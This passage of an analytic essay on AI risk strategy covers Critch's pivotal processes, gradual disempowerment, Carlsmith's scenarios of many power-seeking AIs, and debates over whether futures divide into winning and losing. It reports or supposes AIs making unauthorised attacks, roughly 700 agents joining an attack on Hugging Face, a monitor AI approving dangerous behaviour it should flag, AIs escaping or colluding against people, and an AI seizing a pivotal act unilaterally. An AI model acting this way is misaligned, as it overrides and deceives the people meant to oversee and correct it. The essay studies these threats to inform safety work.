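AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra provide some evidence for both sides. Stricter instructions reduced its unauthorised attacks, but older models made far fewer even without those instructions.

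Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend measuring "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to that from existing models and other technology. This is useful for assessing participation properties, because a model that explains something already in textbooks adds little risk, however alarming the subject. Marginal risk can change quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor reported that openly available models added little cybersecurity risk through automated searches for software flaws, but Astra has since reached OpenAI's Critical level, so that finding is no longer a reliable guide to current systems.

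The setting probably decides the outcome for weak systems and for most ordinary misuse. Even if it also decided the outcome for advanced agents, developers couldn't specify a safe setting without knowing what the agent could do in it, and whether the agent would preserve the safeguards or report that one had failed.

### Critch's case against planning a pivotal act

The arguments about obedience and setting still allow for one agent to cause one decisive event. Critch thinks planning for such an event is itself dangerous. Suppose a company intends to use its AI to burn everyone else's GPUs. Its rivals will fear that it might destroy the world by mistake, so they have a reason to hurry and perform their own pivotal act first. The company also has to employ people willing to destroy other companies' property and violate national borders. Its chief executive might reasonably worry that one of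 them will use an AI against him for a different greater good.

These harms arise before the AI exists, so they don't depend on whether its goals are good. According to Critch, they might outweigh the benefits of the act or prevent it.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch illustrates his alternative with an "AI immune system". The whole internet would become much more secure, and a network of devices could use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal process if several countries and companies each designed, built or installed different parts. He thinks the process would be safer because it wouldn't change the whole world at once, and easier because it would cause less alarm.

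Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounds less frightening than burning GPUs only because it is vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. Another commenter suspected that the devices would need explosives, so the system would in effect fire missiles at suspicious-looking computers, perhaps in another country or after a false alarm.

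The replies seriously weaken Critch's example but do less to weaken his general argument. He had already said that the immune system needed many more details and improvements, and he didn't claim that humanity would manage to coordinate. His point about the intention to perform a pivotal act is convincing whether or not the immune system would work. But he hasn't shown that a process involving many institutions could prevent a catastrophe in time.

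Nuclear power stations offer some support for his approach, since they are safe mainly because of many separate protections rather than one heroic act. The comparison is weaker if the danger is that any developer might build a catastrophic AI, because good protections in one laboratory don't stop another from leaving them out. A pivotal process has to include nearly everyone who could build such a system, or restrain those who don't join.

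If a pivotal process is the best route to a good future, an AI doesn't need enough power to save the world alone. It could help by finding software flaws, drafting treaties or checking whether countries comply with them. Its honesty would matter more, because countries that distrust each other would have to trust its findings. It would also have to be willing to leave the decision to others. An AI determined to save the world might decide that negotiations were too slow and attempt a pivotal act itself.

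### Losing control without a takeover

The 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a catastrophe that may involve no decisive event. Economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually takes over these roles, people lose the influence that came from being needed.

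Each step could be sensible. A company replaces its accountants with AI because its competitors have done so and can charge less. The government then gets more of its revenue from AI companies and less from wages, so it has less reason to care what workers want. Davidson and colleagues, writing about coups, compare a similar danger to the "resource curse", in which governments that depend on oil or mineral revenue often become less accountable to their citizens. As people lose economic power, they find it harder to defend their political power, so the losses can reinforce each other.

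Every AI system could do exactly what its owner asked and still contribute to a future that hardly anyone wanted. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions wouldn't be enough to prevent such a future.

People could improve humanity's chances by asking well-aligned AI to warn them what was happening and suggest laws to prevent it while they still had the power to pass them. But a warning doesn't remove the competition. A company may know that replacing its staff will eventually harm everyone and still do it, because keeping them would put it out of business next year. A country that fears its rivals may act the same way.

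How likely this is depends on whether governments can make rules that apply to all the competitors, which isn't a property of any agent. But some properties of the agents would still affect the outcome. One is how completely they can replace people, since a leader who needs human workers has to listen to them. Another is whether they give their owners honest but unwelcome advice. A third is whether they will help their owners weaken the institutions that protect everyone else, for example by flooding a parliament with misleading arguments against a tax on AI companies.

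The concept of a pivotal event doesn't fit a gradual loss of control well. Historians might be unable to identify the day when people lost control, just as nobody can name the day when a language fell out of ordinary use. If the loss were permanent, the whole process would still be pivotal in its effect, because it would make a large difference a billion years later. Someone watching for a single dramatic event could easily miss it.

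### Vulnerable to many AIs

Carlsmith's global vulnerability condition also covers threats from many AIs, but these AIs do seek power in ways that people didn't intend. People then keep control only while their restrictions work or the AIs refrain from taking it.

Carlsmith distinguishes degrees of exposure. Developers might still be trying to block every route to power with security and monitoring or, worse, they might know that their AI could break out and rely on it not wanting to. Neither case means that disaster is likely. An AI might have no interest in a 1% chance of ruling the world if the attempt required a lot of lying and killing, even if its developers had done nothing to discourage the attempt.

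He also distinguishes three ways in which power-seeking could succeed:

- **Unilateral:** one AI is enough.
- **Coordinated:** several AIs work together. For example, an AI that is supposed to monitor another approves behaviour that it knows is dangerous.
- **Uncoordinated:** several AIs go rogue separately. One company's AI escapes, people ask another company's AI to help catch it, and that one stops obeying them too.

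Because Carlsmith relies on other powerful AIs to prevent the first of these, people would remain exposed to the other two.

A scenario with many AIs needs more explanation than a scenario with one, starting with why all the necessary AIs are misaligned. If they cooperate, the explanation must also cover how they do so and why they prefer each other to human partners, since sharing power with AIs that have different goals leaves less for each. A large group of people could band together and steal one man's possessions, but they rarely do, and only partly because stealing is wrong. If the AIs act separately, the explanation must cover why they all act before people can deal with the first.

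A war might give many AIs a better opportunity to rebel at the same time. One AI's rebellion could also set off others, because they hope to share the rewards or expect people to become more careful afterwards. Roughly 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which shows that AIs can cooperate on a large scale, although these were copies of a few models working on similar tests and so had unusually similar reasons to cooperate.

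Similarity matters because AIs with a common origin may have common flaws. Suppose five powerful AIs each have a 10% chance of going rogue. If their flaws are independent, the chance that all five go rogue is 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one does is about 41%. If they share every flaw, they go rogue together or not at all, so both chances are 10%. Variety among the AIs therefore greatly reduces the risk of a catastrophe that requires all of them, but increases the risk of one that requires only a single rogue AI.

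This is a good objection to judging AIs one at a time. A developer could correctly find that a model is no threat by itself and overlook what a million copies might do together. But agents' properties still matter, and the objection makes some of them more important, including whether an AI will cooperate with other AIs against people, whether it will report them, and how closely its flaws resemble theirs. No company can measure how similar these flaws are by testing its own model, so a regulator would have to assess this across companies.

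### Between winning and losing

Yudkowsky compares possible futures to a deck of cards that has red aces and black aces but no pink ones, meaning that there are no intermediate outcomes. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls the assumption behind this picture "Dichotomy" and doubts that futures divide so neatly into excellent and nearly worthless.

If Dichotomy is false, choosing an AI only by how likely it is to avoid existential catastrophe can be a mistake. Suppose one AI gives a 90% chance of a future worth 60 and another gives an 85% chance of a future worth 80, with existential catastrophe otherwise. If a catastrophe is worth nothing, the second AI has the higher expected value, 68 compared with 54, even though the first is more likely to avoid catastrophe.

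The most optimistic defence of Dichotomy is that any civilisation that becomes good enough will keep improving until it is nearly perfect. One version of this argument is about wealth. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

*U* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*)

Here *x* is what she spends on herself and *y* is what she spends on doing good. The first term levels off as she runs out of things to want, but the second keeps rising in proportion to *y*. If *f*(*x*) is the square root of *x* and *g*(*y*) is 0.01*y*, she spends her first 2,500 units on herself and the rest on doing good. With a million units, she spends 99.75% of her money on doing good, although she cares about it only slightly. Future people may be so rich that they too spend almost all of their resources on doing good.

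The paper's main reply is that people may be wrong about what is good, and might spend the money on endless temples to a favourite god. Some selfish desires also never level off. Two people who each want to be the richest person alive can use any amount of money. A dictator could avoid hearing moral arguments in case they changed his mind. These replies seem right, and if the orthogonality thesis is true, they apply to a superintelligence too.

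Another defence of Dichotomy is that value has a ceiling. A world of a hundred billion free and happy people seems so good that hardly anyone would accept a 99.9% risk of extinction for a 0.1% chance of something better. If that world is already near the ceiling, most futures in which humanity survives and does well might be about equally good. But value doesn't seem to have a floor, because a world full of torture would be much worse if it were ten times as large. Bad futures could then differ enormously in how bad they are, so outcomes still wouldn't fall into two groups.

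The last defence of Dichotomy is that the best possible use of resources may be thousands of times better than almost anything else people are likely to do with them, so a future that missed it would be worth almost nothing by comparison. The evidence is mixed. Dostoevsky said he would give ten years of his life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt during epileptic seizures, but perceived brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the physical intensity of light and sound. The paper leaves the question open, but adds that even such a large difference in value wouldn't establish Dichotomy, because some groups might find the best use and others might not. If those who found it controlled 30% of the resources, the future would be worth about 30% of the maximum.

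According to the paper, someone unsure about all this should also expect a range of outcomes, since averaging a two-peaked forecast with a flatter one puts more probability on the outcomes in between. The paper also acknowledges that this argument is too quick. If the best futures would be far more valuable in a universe where Dichotomy is true, that possibility could dominate the average, and philosophers don't agree on how to compare value between moral theories. The case against Dichotomy is therefore good but not conclusive.

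According to the paper, events other than extinction could also have permanent effects. Groups may divide up space soon after AGI arrives, and the division could last because star systems are so far apart that a defender might hold one against a much stronger attacker. This is a reply to the possible objection that outcomes vary, but the effects of everything except extinction fade over time. Smaller events could matter by leading to permanent ones. For example, a dictator who expects to rule for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and develop AGI before those run out.

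If outcomes come in degrees, more of an agent's properties affect them. An AI that kept everyone alive but permanently enforced its makers' opinions could still lose half of the future's value. Developers would need to consider whether an AI lets people change their minds, how it divides resources between groups with different values, and how it treats digital minds. Small flaws would also be less likely to ruin everything if power were divided, since an AI that controlled a tenth of the resources could waste only that tenth.

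Openness to correction becomes more valuable too, because people could use it to improve a future that was already fairly good. But it would also let a later dictator make that future worse, so its value depends on who can make the corrections.
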